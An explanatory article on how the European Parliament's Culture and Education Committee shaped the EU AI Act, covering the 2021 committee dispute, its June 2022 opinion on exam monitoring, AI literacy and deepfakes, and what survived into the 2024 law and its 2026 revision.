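# The European Parliament Culture and Education Committee's opinion on the EU AI Act

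## How Parliament divided the work on the AI Act in 2021

The European Parliament's Committee on Culture and Education (CULT) adopted its opinion on the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, in June 2022, while Parliament was still working out its position. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate Party member of the European Parliament (MEP), drafted the opinion, which is a set of amendments. It remains of interest mainly for two requests that have close counterparts in the 2024 law: strict rules for software that watches students during exams, and a duty on organisations to make sure that people who work with AI understand it. How hard CULT could press for either depended on a decision about committee powers that Parliament's leaders had made in December 2021, after months of quarrelling.

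### The Commission's proposal

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, then amend the proposal and have to agree on a final text. The Commission presented the AI Act on 21 April 2021. (The introduction to the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Culture and Education* (2022) gives 24 April, which is a slip.)

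The proposal sorted AI into four levels of risk, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the European Parliament's running summary of the file. Article 5 banned a few practices, including social scoring by governments, which means rating people by their conduct. Article 6 and a list in Annex III defined high-risk systems, which companies could sell only under certain conditions. Article 52 required transparency for certain other uses. Makers of chatbots had to design them so that people knew they were dealing with a machine, organisations using emotion recognition had to tell the people exposed to it, and anyone using AI to make a deepfake had to disclose that the content was artificial. All other AI had no new obligations.

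Most of the law's requirements applied to high-risk AI, which meant AI that served as a safety component in products already under EU safety rules or was intended for one of the uses in Annex III. The provider, meaning whoever develops such a system and puts it on the market, had to manage its risks throughout its life (Article 9), examine its data for possible biases (Article 10), keep technical documentation, give customers enough information to interpret its output (Article 13), make human oversight possible (Article 14) and reach an adequate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). Before selling the system, the provider also had to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system met all these requirements. A school that bought the system was called a "user" in the 2021 text and had lighter duties. Adding a use to Annex III therefore made software for that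 use more expensive to build and its provider easier to hold to account, without forbidding the use.

Point 3 of Annex III covered education from the start. It listed systems that decide admission to schools, universities or training institutions, or assign people to them, and systems that assess students, including candidates in admission tests. This covered software that graded an entrance exam, but the annex did not name software that watched candidates by webcam during the exam. The annex had no heading for media or culture. That gap was harder to fix later, because Article 7 let the Commission add new uses only within areas the annex already covered.

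### Three ways for a committee to take part

Parliament does most of its work on a law in committee. The "committee responsible" writes the report on which all MEPs later vote, and its rapporteur, the MEP in charge of the file, drafts it. Other committees may have a smaller or larger role under Rules 56 to 58 of the May 2023 edition of Parliament's Rules of Procedure (European Parliament, 2023).

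An ordinary opinion, under Rule 56, gives a committee the least influence. The opinion committee submits amendments on matters within its own field, by a deadline that the committee responsible sets. The committee responsible must put them to a vote but can reject them all, and the opinion committee cannot table them again before the full Parliament. The opinion committee's chair and rapporteur may attend the relevant meetings as advisers.

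Association, under Rule 57, builds on the same procedure. Parliament uses it when a proposal falls almost equally within the fields of two or more committees, or when different parts of it belong to different committees. The committees then agree on the timetable, and their rapporteurs must keep each other informed and try to agree on the texts they propose. If Parliament and the Council enter conciliation, the formal procedure for resolving deadlocks, the associated committee's rapporteur joins Parliament's delegation.

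An associated committee's powers depend on how the committees divide the text. Their chairs and rapporteurs identify the parts that fall within the associated committee's exclusive competence and the parts on which it shares competence with the committee responsible. On matters of exclusive competence, the committee responsible must accept the associated committee's amendments without a vote. If it does not, the associated committee may table them directly in plenary, the full Parliament. On matters of shared competence, the committee responsible votes on the amendments and may reject them, but the associated committee may then table the rejected amendments in plenary. If the committees cannot agree on how to divide the text, any of them may ask for a ruling from the Conference of Presidents, which brings together Parliament's President and the leaders of the political groups. The Conference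 can divide the text itself or order the committees to lead jointly.

Rule 58 allows committees to lead jointly only if a matter falls inseparably within the remit of several committees and the Conference of Presidents considers it of major importance. The rapporteurs write one draft report, which the committees debate and vote on in joint meetings. The committees can exercise the rights of a committee responsible only when they act together.

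Suppose CULT wanted to add exam monitoring to Annex III. With exclusive competence over education, it could have written the entry itself. With shared competence, it had to persuade the lead committees but could appeal to the full Parliament if they refused. With an ordinary opinion, an amendment rejected in committee would have gone no further unless a political group or enough MEPs tabled it themselves.

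These rule numbers are no longer current. The European Parliament (2024) amended its Rules with effect from 16 July 2024, and Rule 57 in the edition published a year later (European Parliament, 2025) covers committee opinions in general.

### Seven months of dispute

Parliament announced in plenary on 7 June 2021 that the proposal would go to the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO). The European Parliament's *Pöytäkirja* (2022), a set of IMCO meeting minutes with a Finnish cover and an English annex, lists four other committees' claims to more than the ordinary right to comment. The Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) asked to lead jointly with IMCO. The Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) and the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) each challenged IMCO for the lead, and CULT asked for association.

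The proposal's legal basis probably explains part of the trouble. The Commission based most of it on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which is the basis for internal market law, IMCO's area. But it based the limits on police use of live facial recognition and similar techniques on Article 16, which concerns data protection and is much closer to LIBE's work. Because the same text regulated products and protected rights, more than one committee could plausibly claim it.

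Anna Cavazzini, who chaired IMCO, wrote to the chair of the Conference of Committee Chairs, the body that tries to settle such conflicts first, and asked that IMCO keep the lead. The committees negotiated but failed to agree. On 8 October the Conference recommended that IMCO share the lead with JURI and that LIBE, ITRE and CULT become associated committees. Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021), a 14 October report by a German news service, said the supposed solution seemed to be rekindling the conflict.

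On the morning of 1 December, IMCO's coordinators, the MEPs who speak for each political group in the committee, were still waiting for a ruling, according to the minutes of that day's meeting (European Parliament, *Protokol*, 2021). The Conference of Presidents ruled that evening, keeping most of the October plan but swapping LIBE and JURI.

| Committee | Request | Recommendation of 8 October 2021 | Decision of 1 December 2021 |
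|---|---|---|---|
| IMCO | Keep the lead | Joint lead | Joint lead |
| LIBE | Joint lead | Association, shared competence | Joint lead |
| JURI | The lead | Joint lead | Association, exclusive and shared competence |
| ITRE | The lead | Association, exclusive and shared competence | Association, exclusive and shared competence |
| CULT | Association | Association, shared competence | Association, shared competence |

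CULT asked for association, received it in October and kept it in December, so the dispute delayed the committee more than it reduced its influence. It was the only associated committee that received no exclusive competence.

Table.Media reported that the dispute lasted seven months, which is correct counting from the Commission's proposal. Counting from the referral in June, it lasted a little under six. Parliament announced the new arrangement in plenary on 16 December. IMCO and LIBE held their first joint debate on 25 January 2022, nine months after the proposal. The rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, for IMCO and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, for LIBE.

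The episode influenced Parliament's procedures. Table.Media's *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* (2022) opened with the AI Act as its example of what should not happen again. MEPs voted 607 to 11 for new rules on referrals and conflicts of competence, according to Parltrack, an online database of parliamentary records. Disputes continued under the new rules. In December 2025, the committees had to settle another one over who would lead on changes to the AI Act, and IMCO and LIBE again became joint leads, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Committees' dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament*.

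### Which committee had which articles

The decision of 1 December fixed each committee's status. A one-page table by the law firm Taylor Wessing, *KI-VO* (2023), shows which articles each committee covered. According to the table, JURI had exclusive competence over the information that providers must give users (Article 13), human oversight (Article 14), the transparency duties of Article 52 and voluntary codes of conduct (Article 69). ITRE had exclusive competence over accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) and over measures to help small companies and start-ups (Article 55). Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022) likewise lists transparency and human supervision as JURI's exclusive areas.

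The firm's table gives CULT a single entry, a part in the classification of high-risk AI systems. The updated version, Taylor Wessing's *Zuständige Parlamentsausschüsse* (2024), ties that entry to Article 6. IMCO's minutes mention only "shared competences" for CULT and no article, so the link to Article 6 depends on the firm's table alone. The link is plausible because Article 6 gives legal effect to Annex III, which includes education. But Article 6 alone can hardly define CULT's share of the work, since it governs every high-risk use, including those by police forces and border guards, which nobody would have assigned to a culture committee.

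Two more committees, ENVI (environment and public health) and TRAN (transport), gave ordinary opinions. The European Parliament's *Protokoll* (2022), the minutes of a joint IMCO and LIBE hearing on 21 March 2022, marks ITRE, CULT and JURI with an asterisk as associated committees, but not ENVI or TRAN. Table.Media's article of that week did not make this distinction and listed CULT, ITRE, ENVI and TRAN together as committees allowed to give their opinions.

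CULT thus controlled no article of its own. If the law firm's table is right, JURI controlled even Article 52, where CULT later sought disclosure rules for systems that recommend news and culture.

### CULT's claim to education, media and culture

On 19 April 2021, two days before the Commission presented the AI Act, CULT tabled the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in education, culture and the audiovisual sector* (2021). The committee's chair, the German Christian Democrat Sabine Verheyen, was rapporteur. This was an own-initiative report, a text in which Parliament states its views without making law. LIBE took part as an associated committee under Rule 57, the same role CULT would have in relation to LIBE a year later.

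The committee wrote that the development, deployment and use of AI in education "should be classified as high risk", and it called on the Commission to include education in the rules for high-risk applications. Its reasons were that education must keep serving the public good and that data on pupils and students is sensitive. It also warned that AI could produce stereotyped profiles of learners, leading to discrimination, and could spread bad teaching methods on a large scale. But the committee also saw uses for the technology, including spotting learning difficulties and relieving teachers of paperwork. Verheyen called AI "a good servant but a bad master" in the EPP Group's *Regulated Artificial Intelligence is the future of education and culture* (2021), and wanted a qualified teacher to oversee any system that assessed children's needs.

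Parliament adopted the text as a resolution on 19 May 2021, by 623 votes to 12 with 61 abstentions, according to Parltrack. In it, Parliament still asked the Commission to take account of education in its "forthcoming" proposals on AI, although the Commission had published them four weeks earlier. Those proposals met the request in part, since Annex III listed two educational uses of AI as high-risk, but CULT had wanted that status for AI in education as a whole. Much of what the committee later asked for on education was an attempt to close that gap, with a very large majority of MEPs already on record in support.

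The resolution gave CULT less to build on in media and culture. Parliament asked for recommendation algorithms that people can understand, an ethical framework for AI in the media, and legal rules against the malicious use of deepfakes. In its report, the committee also worried that personalised recommendations could narrow the range of opinions people encounter. These demands mostly concern openness and fair treatment, and they fit the transparency duties of Article 52 better than the high-risk list. The committee also stressed that everyone in the EU should learn from an early age what AI can and cannot do, an idea that reappeared in the opinion as "AI literacy".

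Kolaja knew this material well because he had been shadow rapporteur on the Verheyen report, the MEP who negotiates a text on behalf of a political group, in his case the Greens/European Free Alliance. He was officially appointed CULT's rapporteur for the AI Act on 13 July 2021, during the dispute, according to the procedure page of the committee's opinion. However, Table.Media reported on 17 December that CULT and ITRE had only just chosen their rapporteurs. CULT may have named him in July for the opinion it was already entitled to give, then confirmed him once its status was clear.

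The attendance list for the March 2022 hearing records Kolaja as a full member of IMCO and a substitute member of CULT, so the MEP who drafted CULT's amendments belonged to one of the two committees that would vote on them. In *The AI Act from the CULT perspective*, he announced a draft for mid-February that would address the definition of AI, transparency and banned practices as well as the classification of high-risk systems. He wanted practices that endanger fundamental rights banned without exceptions. Rule 56 confines opinions to matters within a committee's own field, and Rule 57 leaves that limit in place. CULT could ask for changes to the rules on facial recognition in the street, but its status as an associated committee gave it little claim to be heard on the subject.

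## The opinion of June 2022: what Kolaja proposed and what the committee adopted

Kolaja asked for tighter limits on facial recognition. His draft opinion would have added uses of AI in education, media and culture to the high-risk list in Annex III and extended the bans in Article 5. The committee kept the additions on education and dropped the others. Much of the text it adopted, including nearly all of its proposal on AI literacy, came from amendments by other members.

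### Kolaja's draft

In the article he wrote before the draft, Kolaja objected mainly to exceptions for public authorities. He argued that governments could invoke security to get around the bans, and cited Hungary, where he said the government had persecuted journalists for questioning its pandemic response. He overstated the problem, since the proposed ban on social scoring applied only to public authorities. But the Commission did allow the police three exceptions to its ban on live facial recognition in public: looking for missing children and other victims, preventing attacks or imminent threats to life, and finding people suspected of serious crimes.

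Kolaja also objected that many providers of high-risk systems would assess their own products, and he wanted an outside body to do it. He wanted academics and civil society to be able to inspect a system's code and training data, ideally by making the software free and open source. Neither idea appears in the opinion the committee adopted.

Kolaja listed the draft's main proposals in its "short justification", an introduction that the European Parliament later published with the adopted opinion. He wanted software to count as high-risk if it monitors students during tests, determines what a student should study, is used by news outlets to create or disseminate machine-written articles, or recommends or ranks audiovisual content. A streaming service's recommendation system would then have had to meet the same requirements as a system that grades entrance exams.

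The two changes to Article 5 went further, because they would have banned certain uses of AI outright. Kolaja proposed to extend the social scoring ban to private bodies. He also wanted a ban in all publicly accessible places on remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. To support this ban, he cited a resolution on AI in policing that Parliament had adopted in October 2021.

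### From 270 amendments to a unanimous vote

CULT discussed the draft on 15 March 2022. Members had one more week to table amendments, and the European Parliament expected a vote in mid-May, but the committee did not vote until 15 June. The European Parliament's *Протокол* (2022), the Bulgarian edition of the minutes, records 270 amendments. The committee adopted 55 and rejected 154, and members withdrew the other 61. The members' own amendments seem to start at number 54, so the first 53 probably came from Kolaja's draft.

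The adopted opinion contains 71 amendments rather than 55, probably because the negotiators wrote compromise amendments, which merge several members' proposals into a new text, and the total in the minutes excludes them. For example, one passage on public places combines phrases from two shadow rapporteurs who disagreed about whether to include the internet.

Victor Negrescu, a Romanian Social Democrat, supplied much of the wording. Parltrack's *57 Amendments of Victor NEGRESCU related to 2021/0106(COD)* includes early versions of the articles on AI literacy and trustworthy AI, and of most of the changes on deepfakes and recommendations. Dace Melbārde, a Latvian shadow rapporteur from the conservative ECR group, generally wanted lighter rules. According to Parltrack's *Activities of Dace MELBĀRDE related to 2021/0106(COD)*, she asked the committee to treat exam monitoring as minimal risk.

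The committee adopted the opinion by 24 votes to 0, with no abstentions. Its supporters ranged from The Left to the far-right Identity and Democracy group and included Melbārde, even though the opinion classed exam monitoring as high-risk. By then the text no longer contained the proposals most likely to divide the groups.

### Why the bans disappeared

The adopted opinion does not amend Article 5. According to European Pirates' *AI Act* (2022), a press release from the day of the vote, most of the shadow rapporteurs considered the article outside the scope of the opinion, so the negotiators left it entirely to the lead committees.

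That is a reasonable reading of CULT's remit, but members did not apply it consistently. The committee adopted amendments on hiring and dismissal (70 and 71), telecommunications networks (64) and fines (62), which are no closer to culture or education than social scoring is. Several members had also tried to change Article 5. Parltrack's *Activities of Martina MICHELS related to 2021/0106(COD)* shows that Michels, the shadow rapporteur for The Left, wanted to delete all three exceptions for the police. Melbārde wanted to narrow the ban on subliminal manipulation by replacing "likely" harm with intended harm. Leaving the article to IMCO and LIBE let the committee avoid an argument it had little power to settle, which may have mattered as much as scope.

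Two of Kolaja's amendments to Article 5 did not make it into the opinion. One, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Marcel KOLAJA related to 2021/0106(COD)*, would have banned exam monitoring of minors altogether, whereas his draft had classed it as high-risk. He argued that because schools have power over their pupils, such intrusive software posed an unacceptable risk to children's privacy and dignity. The other would have banned emotion recognition outside health and research, on the ground that people in different cultures express emotions differently.

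### Why the media entries disappeared

The adopted changes to Annex III also omit Kolaja's proposals on news and audiovisual content. Neither the minutes nor his statement after the vote gives a reason. The closest to an explanation is an amendment by Melbārde, who argued that newsrooms needed automatically written articles to stay competitive and that such uses posed minimal risk if editors supervised them. The committee did not adopt her wording either. Instead it required some systems to disclose how they select news and cultural content, a much lighter obligation than high-risk status.

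Anyone who reads only the first pages of the opinion will miss all this. The short justification still lists the media entries and both bans, though it attributes them to "the Rapporteur", not the committee. Moje Państwo's *EU AI Act*, a Polish summary of the opinion, accordingly reports that the committee wanted to add media and culture to the high-risk list.

### The 71 amendments

Of the 71 amendments, 24 change recitals, 39 change articles, and 8 change Annex III. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs in a law's preamble that explain its articles but create no obligations by themselves.

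| Theme | Amendments | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 6, 15, 16, 20, 27, 31, 65–69 | Two new high-risk uses; a broad definition of education and training institutions |
| AI literacy | 10, 19, 34, 36, 42, 47–49, 61 | A new Article 4b, with references to it in other articles |
| Media, culture and transparency | 18, 25, 32, 33, 51–56 | Deepfake rules for text; an exception for art; disclosure by recommendation systems |
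| Work | 17, 70, 71 | More high-risk uses in employment; information for trade unions |
| Principles and protected values | 1–5, 9, 11–13, 30, 35, 37, 39, 40 | Nine principles for all AI; more weight for democracy and the environment |
| Biometrics and public spaces | 8, 14, 28, 29 | Online spaces as public spaces; more attention to biometrics in schools and workplaces |
| Other high-risk rules | 43–46, 64 | Attention to vulnerable groups and discrimination; telecommunications networks |
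| Research and business | 7, 26, 57, 62 | Protection for academic research; support for small companies |
| Consultation and review | 21–24, 38, 41, 50, 58–60, 63 | Regular reviews of Annex III; a larger role for outside experts |

### Education and the exam example

CULT added two educational uses to the two already on the Commission's list: systems that determine a student's study programme or areas of study (amendment 68) and systems for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests" (amendment 69). Kolaja worried that the first kind could be biased, for example by recommending only boys for computing courses.

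The committee also widened the area as a whole. Amendments 65 to 67 replace "vocational training" with "training", and amendment 31 defines education and training institutions to include preschools, childcare and every kind of lifelong learning. Morten Løkkegaard, a Danish liberal, had wanted to leave out NGOs and companies that train people only in their own line of work, according to Parltrack's *277 Amendments of Morten LØKKEGAARD related to 2021/0106(COD)*, but the committee did not include that exception. Amendment 27 names education and training institutions in the definition of a "user", to make clear that users' duties apply to them.

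Suppose a student takes a university exam at home and the monitoring software reports that she is holding a phone. Under the Commission's text, the provider could argue that its product was not high-risk because it monitored her behaviour rather than assessing her knowledge. If that argument succeeded, the provider would have had no duty under the AI Act to test the software for bias. The university would have had to tell her about the software only if it also inferred her emotions or assigned her to a biometric category.

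CULT's text explicitly listed the software as high-risk. The provider would have had to check its training data for biases, especially any that could lead to discrimination (amendment 44), and design the product so that a person could oversee it. The university would have had to make sure the staff handling the alert understood how such systems go wrong.

Kolaja defended the change with almost exactly this case. If a student's skin is darker than the skin in the training data, he said, the software "may falsely report that you are holding a dark object in your hands" and then report the student for suspected cheating. He named no product or test in which this had happened, so his statement illustrates the risk but doesn't show how often it occurs. It does explain why he wanted systems checked before they reach the market, because a student who fails an exam over a false alarm may find it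 hard to prove the error.

Negrescu had proposed giving people affected by AI a right to an explanation and a right to object to important decisions based largely on its output. The committee adopted neither right. Amendment 52 of the opinion does require information on how to appeal against the use of a system, but only for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

High-risk status was a middle position. Kolaja wanted to ban the software for minors and Melbārde wanted to leave it largely unregulated, while Løkkegaard would have exempted systems that used an internal database and complied with data protection law. Melbārde also got a new recital (amendment 15), possibly in return. It calls AI in education "crucial" for modernising education systems and follows her wording almost exactly.

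Amendment 16 rewrites the recital on education to say that exam monitoring interferes with students' privacy and data protection, but that using AI to check exam papers for plagiarism should not count as high-risk. The committee gave no reason for the distinction. Kolaja's main argument for regulating exam monitoring was that it makes "a huge difference whether you pass the exam or not", and this applies to a false accusation of plagiarism too. The distinction is also legally weak, because Annex III would have covered software that detects prohibited behaviour "during tests", which might include copying, and a recital cannot override the annex.

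### AI literacy

Amendment 36 creates Article 4b, which has four paragraphs. The first requires the EU and its member states to promote AI literacy through education, training and reskilling, with a view to "democratic control" of AI. The second, which contains the main obligation, requires providers and users to take measures to ensure that their staff, and others who operate AI on their behalf, have sufficient AI literacy. Providers and users must consider what those people already know, where the system will be used and whom it will affect.

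The third paragraph sets out what people should learn, including how AI systems work, what kinds exist, their benefits, and the severity and likelihood of their harms. The fourth defines a sufficient level as one that "contributes to the ability of operators to fully comply with" the law and benefit from trustworthy AI. This standard is loose because it sets no minimum amount of training and requires no test, so an employer could meet it with a short course if the system was simple.

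The obligation was nevertheless broad, because it applied to all AI, not only high-risk systems. A school that used a chatbot to draft letters to parents would have had to train the staff who used it. For citizens in general, amendment 10, a recital, says only that people of all ages should learn to recognise harmful or manipulative uses of AI, without giving anyone a right to be taught. The definition in amendment 34 is short: "the skills, knowledge and understanding regarding AI systems".

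Negrescu's version had "developers and deployers" where the committee wrote "providers and users". The committee followed him in also adding the duty to the rules on risk management, information for users, human oversight and the duties of those who use high-risk systems (Amendments 42 and 47 to 49).

### Media and culture

The committee's main changes for media and culture are in Article 52, the transparency article, over which JURI had exclusive competence. Amendment 53 extends the duty to label deepfakes, which covered images, audio and video, to text and scripts. The label would also have to be clear, timely, visible and "repetitive", so a single notice at the start of a long video might not be enough.

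Amendment 54 exempts content from labelling if it is part of an evidently artistic, creative or fictional work. A film director could use AI to recreate a dead actor without labelling the scenes. The Commission's proposal already exempted content where free expression or artistic freedom required it, but CULT's wording made it easier for artists to know that they qualified. The amendment also deletes the exception for deepfakes that the police lawfully use to investigate crime.

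Part of Kolaja's concern about recommendations remained in amendment 55, which would have required providers and users of systems that "recommend, disseminate and order news or creative and cultural content" to disclose the main parameters they used to moderate content and personalise suggestions. A news app might have had to explain that it favoured recent stories and topics the reader had clicked on before. Negrescu had asked for all the parameters. Amendment 56 would have required that people receive this information no later than their first contact with the system, in a form accessible to children and people with disabilities.

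News coverage made these rules sound broader than they were. Amendment 55 covers only selection and distribution, but IEU Monitoring (2022) wrote that the committee wanted more transparency for systems that generate news, and Agence Europe's *Report on opinion of Marcel Kolaja on artificial intelligence adopted* (2022) mentioned systems "creating or distributing" cultural content. An accurate AI-written football report would have needed a label only if it counted as a deepfake, which is doubtful because a deepfake has to mislead people about what is authentic.

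### Principles, research and public spaces

Amendment 35 adds Article 4a, which sets out nine principles for all AI systems: lawfulness, fairness and transparency; human agency and oversight; safety and reliability; privacy; data governance; traceability and accountability; non-discrimination; environmental sustainability; and social responsibility. Negrescu's version included ways to put them into practice, such as mandatory codes of conduct and an assessment that every developer and deployer had to complete. The committee kept the principles but left out these measures, so companies would have had to act in a "socially responsible manner" with little guidance on how to show that they did.

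Amendment 26 says that the AI Act must not affect academic research or the development of AI for that purpose. Melbārde had wanted to protect all research and development, including by companies.

The Commission defined a publicly accessible space as any "physical" place open to the public. Amendment 29, potentially the change with the widest effect, deletes "physical". Michels had proposed adding "virtual" places, while Melbārde and Løkkegaard wanted to state explicitly that online spaces did not count. The definition matters mainly for the Article 5 rules on police use of live biometric identification. CULT did not amend Article 5 itself, but changing the definition might have extended the article's restrictions to the internet.

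### Inconsistencies in the adopted text

The opinion is inconsistent on how often the Commission should review the high-risk list in Annex III. Under Amendment 24, a new recital 86a, the Commission should review the list at least every six months, in consultation with anthropologists, mental health specialists and parent associations, among others. Amendment 41, a new paragraph in Article 7, requires the underlying risk assessment only once a year. The article would have prevailed over the recital. Melbārde and Løkkegaard had both proposed the recital with a "regular" review, which would have avoided the conflict.

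Amendment 32 defines "cultural institutions" at length, from libraries to "architectural ensembles", but no article in the opinion uses the term, which appears only in the recital on public places. The definition came from Michels and would have had no legal effect unless the lead committees used it.

The amendments define deepfakes inconsistently. Under amendment 33 they must feature people, while amendment 53 also includes objects, places and events. A fake video of an explosion with nobody in it would fit only the second definition. Amendment 28 has a similar flaw. It extends biometric categorisation to systems that use other physical or behavioural data, but keeps the Commission's closing words, which limit it to biometric data.

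Other provisions look like remnants of failed proposals. Amendment 61 requires AI literacy "in order to comply with the obligations" of Article 69, but that article concerns voluntary codes of conduct. The wording made sense in Negrescu's version, where the codes were mandatory. Amendment 38 deletes the words "points 1 to 8" from a reference to the areas in Annex III. This would have been necessary if the committee had added a ninth area for media and culture, but it did not, so the deletion has no effect.

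## The same provisions in the 2024 law and its 2026 revision

Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act, a set of amendments to the Commission's proposal, on 14 June 2023. The position was a mandate for talks with the Council, so national governments could still remove anything in it that matched CULT's requests. MEPs approved the negotiated text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary of the vote. Parliament's resolution that day lists CULT's opinion among the documents it took into account, but this is a formality, not evidence of influence, and comparing the texts is more useful.

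### AI literacy

Only the second of the four paragraphs in CULT's Article 4b was kept in the 2024 law, as Article 4. It applied to all AI from 2 February 2025. Providers and deployers (the final law's word for professional users) had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff and others operating AI on their behalf had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They had to consider the same circumstances as in CULT's version.

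The negotiators dropped the paragraph closest to CULT's field, which would have required the EU and its member states to promote AI literacy through education. They also dropped the standard for a "sufficient" level without replacing it. Part of CULT's list of what people should learn moved into the definition of AI literacy. The definition, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, begins with CULT's "skills, knowledge and understanding" and adds awareness of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harm.

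CULT also wanted to repeat the duty in the rules for high-risk systems. Article 26 of the law similarly requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For a university using exam monitoring, this is a firmer obligation than the one in Article 4.

### Education and the ban on inferring emotions

Point 3 of Annex III now lists four high-risk uses in education, up from two in the Commission's proposal, according to Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*:

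- deciding admission to educational and vocational training institutions, or assigning people to them
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or can access
- monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests

The last entry repeats CULT's wording and adds only that the test must take place in the context of an educational or vocational training institution. The list follows CULT's other addition, systems that determine a student's study programme, less closely, since the third entry concerns the level of education, not the subject. Kolaja's example of software that recommends only boys for computing courses would probably count as high-risk only if the software based its recommendations on an evaluation of students' learning or assigned students to an institution.

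CULT's broad definition of education and training institutions did not survive either. Nor did its recital exempting plagiarism checks.

Article 5 bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The committee had not asked for this ban, although Kolaja had proposed it as part of a broader amendment that failed in 2022. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and affects some exam monitoring. A university may not use software that infers nervousness from a student's face, but software that only registers that a student has looked away from the screen is not banned and is instead on the high-risk list.

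It is less clear whether the ban covers software that claims to detect an intention to cheat. The law defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, but the ban mentions only emotions.

### How a listed system can avoid high-risk status

Under the Commission's 2021 text, every use listed in Annex III was high-risk. Article 6(3) of the final law exempts systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. An exempt system must also do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

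A tool that sorts university applications into folders by course could qualify under the first condition. For the third, Recital 53 gives the example of software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern.

The maker of an exam monitoring product would most likely rely on the fourth condition, arguing that the software only flags suspicious moments and that a member of staff then watches the recording and decides. But a flag directs the reviewer's attention to a particular student and moment, so it may well influence the outcome. A listed system also always remains high-risk if it profiles people, which EU data protection law defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including behaviour. Software that watches a student and rates her movements as suspicious seems to fit that definition. The exception might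 cover a tool that only checks whether the webcam is working, but such a tool hardly detects prohibited behaviour.

The provider makes this judgement itself. It has to document its reasons before selling the system, show them to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database.

### Deepfakes, artistic work and published text

The transparency rules moved from Article 52 to Article 50. CULT had wanted deepfake labels to cover text and scripts. The final definition of a deepfake includes only images, audio and video, but the law has a separate rule for text. Anyone who professionally uses AI to generate or manipulate text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that use, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper therefore doesn't have to label an AI-written football report that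 its editor has checked. The result is close to what Melbārde had argued for in CULT.

CULT wanted a full exemption for art but obtained a lighter disclosure duty. ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* shows that the special rule covers evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, so the negotiators added satire to CULT's list. Creators must still disclose that a work contains a deepfake, in a way that does not spoil the work. A director who recreates a dead actor could presumably disclose this in the credits. The law also keeps the exception for lawful police use, which CULT had proposed deleting.

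CULT's request for "repetitive" labels failed. Its amendment on timing was more successful, since people must receive the information no later than their first exposure to the content, in a form that meets accessibility requirements.

### What the negotiators left out

No article in the final law sets out general principles for all AI. CULT had proposed nine, and Parliament's 2023 position included a shorter list. The law mentions seven principles only in recital 27, which is not binding and refers to ethics guidelines that a Commission expert group wrote in 2019. The July 2026 revision added an Article 4a, but it covers the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias, not the principles CULT had proposed under that number.

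Annex III does not list recommendation systems, although Parliament wanted in 2023 to add those of the largest social media platforms. Article 50 does not include the duty CULT proposed to disclose how systems select news and cultural content. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms to publish the main parameters of their recommendations, but it generally does not cover a newspaper's app that recommends only the paper's own articles. The Commission cannot add recommendation systems to Annex III by itself, because Article 7 still limits additions to the areas already listed.

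The law still defines a publicly accessible space as a "physical" place, so CULT's attempt to include the internet failed. The law's research exemption is broader than CULT asked for, covering systems developed solely for scientific research and nearly all research and development before a product reaches the market, including work by companies.

CULT asked for regular reviews of Annex III, and Article 112 requires the Commission to assess every year whether the list needs changing. But in March 2026 the committee complained that the Commission had missed the deadline for the previous assessment.

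### The Commission's case against the literacy duty

In November 2025, nine months after Article 4 began to apply, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation to simplify the AI Act. Under the proposal, companies would no longer have a literacy duty. The Commission and the member states would instead "encourage" them to train their staff.

The Commission argued that a general duty was ineffective because a "one-size-fits-all solution" did not suit every kind of provider and deployer. It added that the duty created extra compliance work, particularly for smaller companies, and that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not the law required it. It cited "experience shared by stakeholders" and unspecified data as evidence.

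A bakery using a chatbot needs less training than a bank using AI to assess loans, and Article 4 already allowed for this by requiring organisations to consider the context and the people affected. A better complaint would have been that the law did not define a "sufficient" level of AI literacy, which left companies unsure whether they had done enough.

### CULT's second opinion

CULT responded with an opinion drafted by Emma Rafowicz, a French Social Democrat, which it adopted on 5 March 2026 by 18 votes to 0 with three abstentions. It was not an associated committee this time. The procedure page in the opinion, dated 6 March, records a joint procedure for IMCO and LIBE and no special status for CULT.

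In many of its 29 amendments, CULT asked for more attention to education, culture, the media or children, but in about a dozen it defended the 2024 law against the Commission's changes. It deleted the Commission's new Article 4. This would have kept the old duty on companies in force. CULT gave no formal justification, but in a new recital it described public education programmes as a complement to the training that organisations give their staff. On that view, government encouragement could not replace the duty on companies. The recital also linked AI literacy to the "democratic governance" of AI, reviving an idea from 2022.

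The committee also opposed two changes that affected education. One would have postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and the other would have ended registration for listed systems whose providers consider them not to be high-risk.

In 2022 the negotiators had treated Article 5 as outside CULT's remit, but in 2026 the committee itself proposed a new ban on AI that can produce sexualised images of people and facilitate sharing them without consent. The final law contains a similar but narrower ban. CULT also wanted the article on detecting bias to forbid the use of children's personal data, which could have made it harder to find out whether school software treats some pupils unfairly. The final article has no such clause.

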